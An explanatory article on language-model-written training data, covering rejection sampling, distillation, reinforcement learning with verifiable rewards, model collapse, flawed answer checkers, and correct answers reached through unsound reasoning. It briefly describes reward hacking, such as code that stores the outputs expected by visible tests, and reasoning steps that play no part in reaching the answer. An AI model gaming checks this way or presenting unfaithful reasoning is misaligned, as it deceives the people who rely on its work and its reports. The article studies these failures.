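# Training data written by language models: quality, false reasoning and inherited reward hacking

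## How language models write training data for other models

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by choosing one token after another. Developers first fit the model to trillions of tokens of general text, which is called pretraining. In post-training, they fit it to a smaller body of worked examples and graded attempts so that it can act as an assistant, write programs or solve maths problems. People used to write the worked examples, but language models now write a large share of them. Data written by a model is called synthetic data, whether or not a tool such as a compiler has checked it. The model that writes the data is called the teacher, and the model that trains on it is called the student. The teacher may be an earlier copy of the student.

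Language models became reliable enough to write and judge training data with the class of OpenAI's GPT-4, according to Nathan Lambert in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training. Public datasets have since grown from 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens in Stanford Alpaca (2023) to 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens in OpenThoughts 3 (2025). The average length rose from roughly 200 tokens per prompt to more than 8,000. Much of the extra length is reasoning, the written steps that a model produces before its answer.

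### Why developers use it

Developers usually use models to write training data because it is cheaper than paying people. Lambert estimates that a human judgement about which of two answers is better costs between $1 and $10 or more, while a model's judgement costs less than a cent. This saves human labour, but it can increase the energy used for computing. Katherine Lambert and Luccioni (2026) measured the electricity used in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*. Fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter student model on a dataset's existing answers took 7.0 kilowatt-hours. When a 32-billion-parameter teacher model first replaced those answers with its own, the total rose to 16.65 kilowatt-hours, for almost the same quality. With a 7-billion-parameter student, using the teacher's answers took more energy and produced a worse model. Teacher-written data is worth the extra energy mainly when many students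 and experiments reuse it.

Human text is also scarce, especially text that shows someone working through a hard problem. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek gives this scarcity as a reason for moving away from human-written reasoning, and adds that a model that copies human solutions can't exceed their quality. Even pretraining now uses synthetic text. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the data company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the project, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. The largest Trinity model was trained on 17 trillion tokens in total.

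A third attraction is that developers can generate harder problems when they need them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that makes research questions steadily more complex until a strong web-browsing model fails on them.

### Two problems on their way into a training set

One example of a maths problem is to find how many positive whole numbers below 1000 are divisible by 7 but not by 11. The answer is 130. An example of a coding problem is to write a program that reads a map of towns and roads and prints the smallest number of roads between two given towns. Both are far easier than any problem a laboratory would now use, but they would go through the same steps as the hard ones.

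The chipmaker NVIDIA documents that route in unusual detail in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). To train a model specialised in reasoning, its engineers first collected prompts. They kept 95,164 maths problems after discarding trivial ones. For code, they took about 14,000 problems from a decade of programming competitions and added 4,000 hard ones from an existing dataset. Developers also commonly remove problems that resemble the tests they will use to evaluate the student. For an earlier model, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA dropped any maths sample that shared a run of nine words or tokens with a standard benchmark.

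The teacher then attempts each problem several times. It chooses tokens partly by chance, so each attempt yields a different reasoning path. In one attempt at the maths problem, it counts 142 multiples of 7 below 1000, subtracts the 12 that are also multiples of 11, and gets 130. In another, it makes a mistake in the subtraction and gets 129. For the coding problem, one candidate program searches outward from the first town and prints the right number, while another has a typing error and will not run. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, wrote an average of 7.8 responses for each of 353,000 maths prompts. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a newer DeepSeek model served as the teacher and wrote ten candidate programs per coding problem.

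For the maths data in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a separate model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, compared each path with the reference answer, and the engineers kept only the paths it judged correct. The path ending in 129 would be dropped and the one ending in 130 kept. This left 545,431 examples, between five and six per problem. The only filter the report gives for the coding solutions is whether the program compiles, so a program that compiles but prints the wrong number of roads passes. Stricter pipelines run the program. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), a paper on models that work at a computer's command line, reports experiments with keeping only the attempts that pass the tests.

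Sampling many attempts and keeping those that pass is called rejection sampling. If $q$ is the teacher, $x$ a prompt, $y$ an attempt and $c$ a check that returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the training set is

$$\mathcal{D}=\{(x,y) : y\sim q(\cdot\mid x),\ c(x,y)=1\}.$$

The training data is everything the teacher wrote that the check accepted. A check that uses only the final answer or the test result is called an outcome filter.

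### Training on what the filter kept

The student then goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training it to reproduce the kept examples token by token. With $p_\theta$ for the student and $\theta$ for its adjustable parameters, SFT minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}),$$

so at each position the student should give high probability to the token that actually comes next in the example. The sum has no term for whether a step is true. If a kept path contains a false step, training pushes the student towards it with the same weight as towards the true ones.

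Distillation is the wider name for training a student on a teacher's outputs so that it acquires the teacher's abilities. In its classic form it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}}(\theta)=\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. The student should match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, including the ones the teacher did not choose. This requires access to those probabilities, and a company that buys answers from a rival's service gets only the text. In that case, as van Duijn and colleagues show, the teacher's distribution shrinks to the single token it wrote and the formula turns into the SFT loss. Most of what people now call distillation is therefore SFT on a teacher's writing.

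In use, a student model has to continue its own text, including any mistakes, but training only on the teacher's text gives it no practice at this. On-policy distillation addresses this weakness by having the student write the attempt while the teacher scores each token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using separate expert models for mathematics, coding and other domains to teach a single student this way, and NVIDIA did the same with more than ten specialists.

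Reinforcement learning often follows. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) the student makes its own attempts and an automatic check $r$ scores them. The objective is to maximise

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

the average score of the student's own attempts. For *DeepSeek-R1*, the model had to put its maths answer in a marked box, where a rule could compare it with the reference, and a compiler ran its programs against test cases. The developers deliberately placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. For each question the model made 16 attempts, and the algorithm, called GRPO, gave each attempt an advantage,

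$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

that is, its reward relative to the other attempts at the same question. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts at the maths problem end in 130 and earn a reward of 1, leaving aside a second reward for correct formatting. The mean is 0.25, each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the four more likely and the tokens of the twelve less likely, with limits on how far a single update can go. On the problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition, a version of the model with no SFT at all rose from 15.6% to 77.9% under this regime.

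The order of these stages can vary, and a model that has finished reinforcement learning is an obvious teacher. DeepSeek alternated SFT and reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned a model on a few thousand starting examples, applied reinforcement learning, used rejection sampling to produce data for another round of SFT, then applied reinforcement learning again. It also fine-tuned smaller students on about 800,000 samples curated with the finished model. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that these students did better than the small models DeepSeek had tried to train directly with reinforcement learning. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) likewise describes adding successful attempts from early reinforcement learning runs to the SFT data. Behavior that one model learns through reinforcement learning can therefore end up in the next model's training data.

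### What makes an example good

"Quality" in this literature covers at least six different properties, and an example can do well on one and badly on another.

| Property | The question it asks | Usual check |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Does the result match the reference or pass the tests? | Common where a reference or tests exist |
| Valid steps | Does each step hold, and does it support the next? | Uncommon; sometimes a judge model rates the reasoning |
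| Honest satisfaction of the task | Does the solution do what the prompt asked for? | Uncommon; hand-written rules or a judge model |
| Diversity | Do the examples differ in subject and method? | Removal of near-duplicates, several teachers |
| Difficulty | Is the problem hard enough to teach something? | Share of attempts that succeed |
| Fit to the student | Can this particular student learn from this text? | Mostly trial training runs |

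Answers and difficulty get the most attention, largely because a computer can measure both. Difficulty also matters to RLVR because if every attempt at a problem succeeds, each attempt's reward equals the group's mean and the model learns nothing from them. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes one round of coding practice that excluded every problem the model already solved in all eight attempts, which left only 3,500 problems.

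Diversity is harder to measure, and it trades off against correctness. Van Duijn and colleagues cite work in which more random sampling produced more varied data with more errors. They also consider model collapse, the loss of rare content when models train on one another's output over several generations, the defining risk of using model-written training data. Lambert calls it "an outdated worry" and says it mostly happens when a single model trains on its own unfiltered output. Still, both recommend mixing in human data.

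A stronger model can be a worse teacher if its data doesn't suit the student. Small students sometimes gain more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a leading model's long reasoning. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) attributes part of the problem to style, and proposes that the teacher write the tokens that carry the skill while the student writes those that carry only style. NVIDIA found a similar mismatch during on-policy distillation. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that a brief round of SFT beforehand on the teacher's kind of data raised the student's final score on a test of office work from 35.3 to 46.7, but made almost no difference on a test of expert knowledge.

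Checking the final answer doesn't show whether the steps are sound or the solution is honest. For mathematical proofs, where the steps matter most, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* gives two rules for keeping a response, that it follow the requested structure and that it not reach the length limit. NVIDIA did have a judge model rate the reasoning in some of its science data. It was more careful with examples of software repair, because raw attempts contained patterns that "while completing the task, would teach undesirable behaviors". Its filter removed attempts that, for instance, used forbidden version-control commands or edited code without ever running a test. For a smaller model, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a judge removed responses that passed an automatic instruction checker but followed the instructions only superficially. These measures each cover particular kinds of data, whereas checking the answer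 is close to routine.

Van Duijn and colleagues write that synthetic data inherits the failure modes of the model that generated it. Two of those failures can easily pass an answer check. One is hallucinated reasoning, in which steps are false, invented or unsupported but read as sound. A reasoning path for the maths problem might claim 143 multiples of 7 below 1000 and 13 multiples of 77. Both counts are one too high because they include 1001, but the errors cancel in the subtraction and give the correct answer, 130. The other is reward hacking, which means obtaining the score in a way that fails the intended task. A program for the coding problem might store the right outputs for the maps in the visible tests instead of searching. Each is a false positive, an example that the check accepts although it is wrong or does not do the task, and SFT trains the model to copy it like any other example.

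## What an answer check keeps and what it lets through

Hallucinated reasoning and reward hacking both enter a training set as false positives of the outcome filter, so the same formula applies to each.

### The share of bad examples after filtering

Suppose a teacher attempts a problem $N$ times. Let $s$ be the probability that an attempt properly solves the problem and passes the check, and $f$ the probability that it passes without properly solving it. On average the filter keeps $Ns$ good examples and $Nf$ false positives, so the share of false positives in the kept data is

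$$\frac{Nf}{Ns+Nf}=\frac{f}{s+f}.$$

The number of attempts cancels out. Sampling more attempts at the same problem gives more data, but the data is no cleaner.

On an easy problem with $s=0.60$ and $f=0.03$, the filter keeps 60 good attempts and 3 false positives out of 100, so 4.8% of the kept attempts are false positives. On a hard problem with $s=0.05$ and the same $f$, it keeps 5 good attempts and 3 false positives, and the share rises to 37.5%. The share is higher because the filter keeps far fewer good attempts, while the number of false positives stays the same.

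Using the same $f$ for both problems is generous to the hard one, because a teacher that fails more often has more chances to pass falsely. On the easy problem, 3 of the 40 failed attempts pass, or 7.5%. If 7.5% of the 95 failed attempts on the hard problem also passed, about 7 would get through and the share would be 59%. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, write the formula in this second way. With $\alpha$ for the teacher's true success rate and $\varepsilon$ for the fraction of failed attempts that pass, the share is

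$$\Psi=\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon},$$

which is $f/(s+f)$ with $s=\alpha$ and $f=(1-\alpha)\varepsilon$. They hold $\varepsilon$ constant to keep the analysis simple, and acknowledge that a multiple-choice question is easier to guess than an open one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) lets the check's error rates differ from task to task, which is more realistic.

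### Why faults gather on hard problems

More attempts do change which problems end up in a dataset. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of the easy and hard problems above, and the developers keep one accepted solution for each problem that yields any. With one attempt per problem, 8.5% of the kept solutions are false positives. The share rises to 16.6% with ten attempts and 21% with fifty. The easy problems yield a solution almost immediately, so the extra attempts mostly add hard problems, where more than a third of the accepted solutions are false. Developers also discard easy problems because a model learns little from them, and this raises the share in the same way.

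Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this rise in code. They had models of different strengths write at least 200 solutions to each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and ran the solutions that passed the original tests on many more hidden tests. As they allowed more attempts per task, a larger share of the passing solutions failed the hidden tests. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama models, a difference they could not explain. Many of the failures look like ordinary mistakes. For example, one task was to find the positive numbers in a list, and a solution that turned decimals into whole numbers passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

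Weaker models also had a larger share of false positives, mostly on tasks with poor tests. This limits the accuracy of a weak teacher's filtered solutions to $s/(s+f)$, however many attempts it makes. For several models, this limit was below the accuracy of a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues expect the same limit to constrain students trained on such data, but they did not train any.

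Human graders found a similar pattern in mathematics. Rao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answer each problem up to eight times. Three mathematics PhDs graded 100 accepted responses from each of three groups of problems, with one grader per response. False positives made up 28% of the graded responses for problems first passed within two attempts, 35% for those first passed on the third or fourth, and 49% for those first passed between the fifth and the eighth. The first group left out problems on which both early attempts passed, so 28% is not the rate for problems that are easy for the model. Two language models that judged larger samples found the same trend but much lower rates, 24.4% and 12.6% for the hardest group.

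### What an outside check adds

Even a check that lets some errors through can improve a model, because it can carry information about the task that the model lacks. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) sets out when this is possible. Let $X$ be the task, meaning whatever makes an answer right or wrong, $D$ the training data and $Z$ the trained model. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the task.

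If training uses nothing except the data, the task can affect the model only through the data, which gives the chain $X\to D\to Z$. There are two ways to count the information that the data and the model together hold about the task. One starts with the data's share, $I(X;D)$, and adds what the model contributes for someone who already has the data. In this chain that is nothing, so the total is just $I(X;D)$. The other starts with the model's share, $I(X;Z)$, and adds what the data contributes for someone who already has the model. That amount cannot be negative, so the total is at least $I(X;Z)$. It follows that

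$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;D).$$

This is the data processing inequality. No processing of the data can add information about where the data came from.

When a model trains on its own unfiltered output, the chain becomes longer: $X\to Z_t\to D_t\to Z_{t+1}$, where $X$ is the task, $Z_t$ is the model at round $t$, $D_t$ is the data it writes, and $Z_{t+1}$ is the next model. The same inequality gives $I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t)$, so the next model holds at most as much information about the task as the last one. Random sampling alone does not help, because it produces varied attempts without a way to tell which are right.

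An outside signal $S$, such as a reference answer or a test suite, changes the bound to

$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;D)+I(X;S\mid D).$$

The extra term is the information about the task that the signal adds beyond the data. In the maths problem, comparing the teacher's answers with the reference answer can add information if the teacher sometimes answers 130 and sometimes 129, but adds none if it always answers 130.

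Li and colleagues give an example of the closed loop from their own work. They trained a judge model to infer a user's requirements from the conversation, such as a preference for concise replies, and decide whether responses met them. They then trained the judge repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts. It accepted fewer responses in every round until it rejected nearly all of them, although the responses themselves had not changed. Its criticisms in any single round looked plausible. The paper gives no figures for this case, and the inequality does not predict the direction of the drift, so it would be equally consistent with a judge that came to accept everything.

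The inequality also sets only an upper limit. A positive extra term allows a model to improve but does not guarantee that it will.

Another limitation of mutual information is that it ignores the computation needed to reach an answer, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. By this measure the answer 130 adds nothing to the question, because the question already determines it. But a student that cannot yet do the calculation can still learn from seeing it done. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned to play at a superhuman level from the rules alone. A model's own computation can therefore produce useful training data even when it adds almost no information in the formal sense.

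### Model collapse

Models trained repeatedly on unfiltered model output tend to lose information, which is called model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an early stage, in which rare content disappears, from a late stage, in which the output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. The main cause is that every dataset is finite. If a model produces some fact once in 10,000 examples and generates only 1,000 examples to train its successor, the successor probably won't learn that fact or pass it on.

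They tested this by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and then training each new generation on the previous one's output. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 20 to 28 when they kept none of the original data. When they included a random 10% of the original data in every round, the model got only slightly worse.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked whether collapse depends on discarding the old data. They trained sequences of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the earlier data, the error on test stories rose with each generation. When they added the output to the earlier data instead, the error stayed level or fell, even though the original stories became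 a smaller share of the data each time. With image models, the error still rose when data accumulated, but much more slowly than when it was replaced. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the "real" data in the language experiment came from a fixed outside source, not from human writers.

It is still unclear how much real data is enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) proves that a high enough ratio of human to synthetic data keeps a sequence of models close to a stable distribution, but this guarantee requires a higher ratio than earlier proofs implied. Those proofs measured distance in a way that makes even completely different distributions look close when there are many possible outcomes. In the new analysis, the ratio that guarantees a small error grows faster than the number of outcomes raised to the power 2.5. For 10,000 possible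 tokens, that means on the order of ten billion human examples for each synthetic one. Such a ratio is sufficient, but the experiments above limited the damage with far lower ratios.

Real data helps preserve variety, but it only dilutes false positives. Filtering can remove wrong examples, though *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) notes that nobody has yet thoroughly evaluated it as a protection against collapse.

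### When a check is informative but biased

A check can carry information about the task and still have a consistent bias, which Li and colleagues argue does more harm than random error. In one test, a judge model scored 1,000 responses against several requirements, 16 times each, and gave identical verdicts every time for only 24% of the responses. Reinforcement learning with this judge still produced a model that did well on unfamiliar tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to random errors cancelling out over many examples.

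They got a different result when the error followed a pattern. They trained a judge to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, taking all the correct examples from Google's Gemini models, which wrote at length, and all the incorrect ones from MiMo, a terser family of models. The labels were accurate, but the judge learned to recognise length and style. Its training reward kept rising after its accuracy on a balanced set stopped improving, and its written reasoning still looked like careful checking. Balancing the sources fixed the problem.

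Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, work out where a biased check leads over many rounds. Their proof concerns linear regression, in which a model estimates a list of numbers $\theta^\star$. The check has its own estimate, $\theta_c$, and accepts examples that lie close enough to it. Let $e_k$ be the expected squared distance between the model's estimate and $\theta_c$ after $k$ rounds of generating, filtering and retraining. Then

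$$e_k\le \rho^{2k}e_0+\text{sampling noise},\qquad 0<\rho<1.$$

If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the noise vanishes and the model ends up at $\theta_c$, whether or not $\theta_c$ is the truth. The early rounds can still bring the model closer to the truth, because the filter removes random error. These gains later stop or reverse if the check is slightly biased, and filtering makes the model worse if the check is strongly biased. A stricter check brings the model to the same end point sooner.

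Their experiments with neural networks broadly fit this account. An image model that started from 500 real handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds of filtered retraining, then levelled off at an error score of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on all 60,000 real digits. With weaker checks, it levelled off earlier or got worse. SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, improved at summarising news for several rounds and then levelled off, while unfiltered retraining brought no real gain. The check in that experiment was close to ideal because it compared each summary with a reference summary. The proof also assumes a single true model to aim for, which may not exist for open-ended writing.

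### How answer checkers err

Answer checkers for mathematics make systematic errors too. These programs extract an answer from the model's text, put it in a standard form and compare it with the reference. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four checkers by rewriting reference answers in 43 ways. A checker made an error if it rejected a rewrite that kept the meaning, such as adding a full stop, or accepted one that changed it, such as adding one to a number. The audit produced 307,420 verdicts in 14 categories without human grading.

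| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from the DeepSeek-Math line | 95.2% | Whitespace and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Three-stage checker comparing text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | Unreduced answers it could not process (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, default setting for LaTeX, a notation for typesetting maths | 79.9% | Whitespace and punctuation (93.0%) |
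| Math-Verify, setting for plain expressions | 53.8% | Whitespace and punctuation (74.1%) |

Each checker's acceptance rate covers only the kinds of answer it claims to handle. Both settings of Math-Verify accepted 1/2 written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. The two settings disagreed on 49.9% of all the equivalent pairs, so a developer could keep quite different data from the same teacher by changing one setting.

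The clearest false positives came from the three-stage checker. It accepted every wrong answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller, because it tolerates an error of one part in 10,000 and so treats 10,001 as equal to 10,000. It would reject 129 for the maths problem, but it would accept every off-by-one answer in a dataset of counting problems with large answers. The other three checkers rejected all the off-by-one answers. The average false-positive rate for these answers, 16.0%, doesn't show the split at 10,000.

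The audit did not involve training a model, and real responses will not contain these variants in the same proportions. Of the 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 were synthetic. Without them, acceptance ranged from 57.5% to 88.3% across checkers, so the large differences remain.

Wrongly rejecting correct answers affects the data differently from wrongly accepting incorrect ones. A stray full stop can lead a checker to drop sound and lucky paths alike, so the share of lucky paths may hardly change, but the dataset becomes smaller and can become narrower. Math-Verify's default setting rejected 37.5% of the equivalent answers in set notation, so a dataset filtered with it would lose many problems of that kind. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) points out that tests for code can also make both kinds of error.

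These figures cover only mistakes in comparing final answers, which are one part of $f$. Even a perfect answer checker would accept the path that reaches 130 through two cancelling errors, because its final answer is correct.

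## Correct answers reached by false reasoning

Hallucinated reasoning, meaning false, invented or unsupported steps that read as sound, gets past an answer check whenever the final answer is right. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, print an example from a small model that they had trained with RLVR on maths problems. The problem asks for the area of the region where $y\ge|x|$ and $y\le 3-|x|$. In shortened form, the model's solution was:

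1. The lines $y=x$ and $y=3-x$ meet at $(1.5,\,1.5)$.
2. The region has three corners, one at that meeting point and the others at $(3,3)$ and $(-3,3)$.
3. This is a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5.
4. Its area is $\tfrac12\times6\times1.5=4.5$.

The answer is correct, but the second step is false. The region is a square standing on one corner, with vertices at $(0,0)$, $(1.5,\,1.5)$, $(0,3)$ and $(-1.5,\,1.5)$. The point $(3,3)$ is outside it, because $y$ cannot exceed 0 when $x$ is 3. The answer is still correct because the triangle happens to have the same area as the square.

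### The forms it takes

The triangle is an invented fact, but a model can also reach a correct answer after misquoting a formula or misreading a definition. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that asks for the last digit of a tower of 24 powers of 24. The model misread the definition and used a tower of four, but the last digit is 6 either way.

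A model can also jump to the correct answer without justification. In the same study, Llama-3.1-70B answered a competition problem in seven steps, with headings that described deriving a formula and simplifying it. It never wrote the formula down, but it gave the correct answer, 245. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, call such a sudden correct result a miracle step. In one of their examples, the model solved its own mistaken equation, got −827, and continued on the next line with the correct value, 73.

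Sometimes the model guesses an answer and then confirms it. One problem in the study by Mang and colleagues asks for all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation for every positive whole number. After two failed attempts, the model wrote down the correct pair without deriving it, checked it for the number 1, and declared it the only solution.

Errors can also cancel, as in the path that counts 143 multiples of 7 and 13 multiples of 77. The form of the question often allows a wrong result to produce the correct answer. A model that computes a probability as 9/20 instead of 7/22 still gets full marks if the problem asks for the sum of the numerator and denominator, which is 29 in both cases.

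Finally, the written steps may play no part in reaching the answer. In an extreme case reported by Yu and colleagues, a Llama model's reasoning on a logic puzzle shrank during training to "reasoning process here", a placeholder from the prompt. Unused steps are usually more plausible than that, and may even be true. They are misleading because they appear to show how the model reached its answer, when it already had the answer before writing them. A reader cannot detect this from the text alone.

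### How often it happens

Wang, Yang and colleagues had people read solutions by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5-Math models, all from 2024. They defined the false positive rate as the share of automatically accepted answers that had unsound reasoning, ignoring small slips that did not affect the result. For the largest Qwen2.5-Math model, the rate was higher on harder sets of problems. Larger models did not always have lower rates. On the AIME, an American maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the general model Llama-3.1-70B had a higher rate than a specialised maths model with 1.5 billion parameters, mainly because it made more logical errors and jumps in reasoning. The study did not include models trained to write long reasoning.

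In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models from early 2025. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience reviewed the solutions in three rounds, with a different annotator for each round. On 146 problems with a definite answer, the models answered 80.1% correctly, but the reviewers accepted the reasoning for only 39.7%. About half of the correct answers had unsound reasoning. Across all the flawed solutions, including proofs, logical fallacies accounted for 59.8% and guessing for 34.1%.

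Some of these problems came from OpenMathReasoning, an NVIDIA dataset that developers use for SFT. According to the paper's text, 57.7% of the solutions from this dataset were flawed, but its table lists 57.7% as the share of correct answers with *sound* reasoning. If the table is right, 42.3% of the correct answers had flawed reasoning.

Mang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from 2025, with a reward for the final answer only. They collected 680 responses, four for each of 170 problems from four maths benchmarks, and four PhD students read them. The students sorted the faults into six types:

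- applying an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero (34 cases)
- reaching the right number by coincidence (22)
- generalising from a few tested cases (21)
- miracle steps (21)
- making an unproven assumption that happened to hold (18)
- making an error that did not affect the answer (15)

They also tested four leading models of the time on 32 problems chosen to provoke the fault. On each problem, the small model had reached the right answer at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning.

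| Counted by | Model | Problems | Unsound reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | Chinese olympiad preliminaries | 24 of 52 (46%) |
| | | International Mathematical Olympiad | 13 of 13 (100%) |
| | | OpenMathReasoning | 22 of 52 (42%) |
| Mang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base after RLVR | Four maths benchmarks | 152 of 403 (38%) |
| | GPT-5 | 32 selected problems | 4 of 29 (14%) |
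| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32 selected problems | 8 of 27 (30%) |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 32 selected problems | 11 of 26 (42%) |
| | o4-mini | 32 selected problems | 12 of 25 (48%) |

The rates for the last four models come from one attempt per problem on a deliberately adversarial set, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high, because its solutions were so brief that the readers could not always follow them. GPT-5, the newest model in the table, dates from August 2025, and the models that write training data in late 2026 may do considerably better.

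The share of faulty solutions also depends on what the readers count as a fault. Mang and colleagues counted errors that did not affect the answer, which Wang, Yang and colleagues left out. The most common fault in the six-part list, the unchecked condition, is arguably a lack of rigour rather than a false statement, and many human solutions would have the same gap. The share of solutions that contain something false is therefore lower than 38%, though miracle steps and coincidences alone account for about a third of the listed cases.

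Correct answers to harder problems are generally more likely to rest on unsound reasoning, as in the studies of accepted solutions described earlier. In the pooled human labels for this model and a second one trained with a different reward, 14% of correct answers on MATH500, a set of school competition problems, had unsound reasoning. The share was 41% on the AIME, 45% on the AMC (an easier American competition) and 53% on OlympiadBench.

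There is less evidence outside mathematics. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from a range of models to 2,500 university-level problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Experts found that 16.98% of all responses reached the right answer through a flawed derivation. The share among right answers must be higher, since the total includes responses with wrong answers.

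### Problems that yield only unsound solutions

Pass@N, a common measure of a model's ability, is the share of problems for which at least one of $N$ attempts reaches the right answer. Mang and colleagues compared it with a verified version, which also requires Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the reasoning sound. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, with 1,024 attempts at each, a model they had trained with rewards for correct answers scored 26.7% on the verified version, 31.2 percentage points below its standard score. The model therefore solved roughly nine of the 30 problems only with reasoning that Gemini rejected. A developer who keeps sampling until such a problem yields a correct answer will add only unsound solutions to the training set.

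They then replaced the reward for the final answer with one for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme, or rubric, for each training problem, with credit for things like checking conditions and linking each step to the next. They trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model to mark solutions against these rubrics and used its marks as the reward in reinforcement learning. The verified score rose to 62.6% and the gap narrowed to 21.3 points. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which the researchers attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

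However, Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the marks used to train the reward model, and judged the results. Human readers found a smaller improvement. They found that 152 of the answer-rewarded model's 403 correct answers had unsound solutions (37.7%), compared with 153 of the rubric-rewarded model's 457 (33.5%). The number of sound solutions rose from 251 to 304. The rubric reward seems to have taught the model to solve more problems properly and to replace some serious faults with minor ones, without reducing the number of unsound solutions.

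### Where the right answers come from

If the written reasoning does not produce the answer, the answer must come from something else. Mang and colleagues made the model give a final answer with no written steps and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. On the AIME, which has 1,000 possible answers, 64 random guesses would include the correct one only 6.4% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the correct one for 83% of the problems on which it had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of unsound solution.

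The researchers think memory of problems and answers from pretraining is a likely cause. A model that partly remembers an answer can abandon a failing derivation and give that answer instead, and a reward based only on the final answer then reinforces this behavior. The evidence for this link is a correlation, however, and a model may also use cues in the question to narrow down the plausible answers. The candidate answers did tend to fall in a range that suited each problem.

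### Testing whether the steps matter

Yu and colleagues measure directly whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after $k$ tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ that it gives to its original answer. If the full reasoning has $T$ tokens, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

$$\text{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big).$$

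Each term uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of distance between two sets of probabilities, to compare the probability of giving that answer after $k$ tokens with the probability after all $T$ tokens. Suppose a model gives 130 a probability of 0.9 as soon as it has read the maths problem, and the probability stays at 0.9 through every reasoning step. Its CIR is 0 because the steps didn't change the probability. If the probability stays near 0 until the final subtraction, CIR is high.

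For a second measure, the sufficiency of reasoning (SR), the researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the steps to an answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. A low average means that the steps are too vague for a reader to follow without the question.

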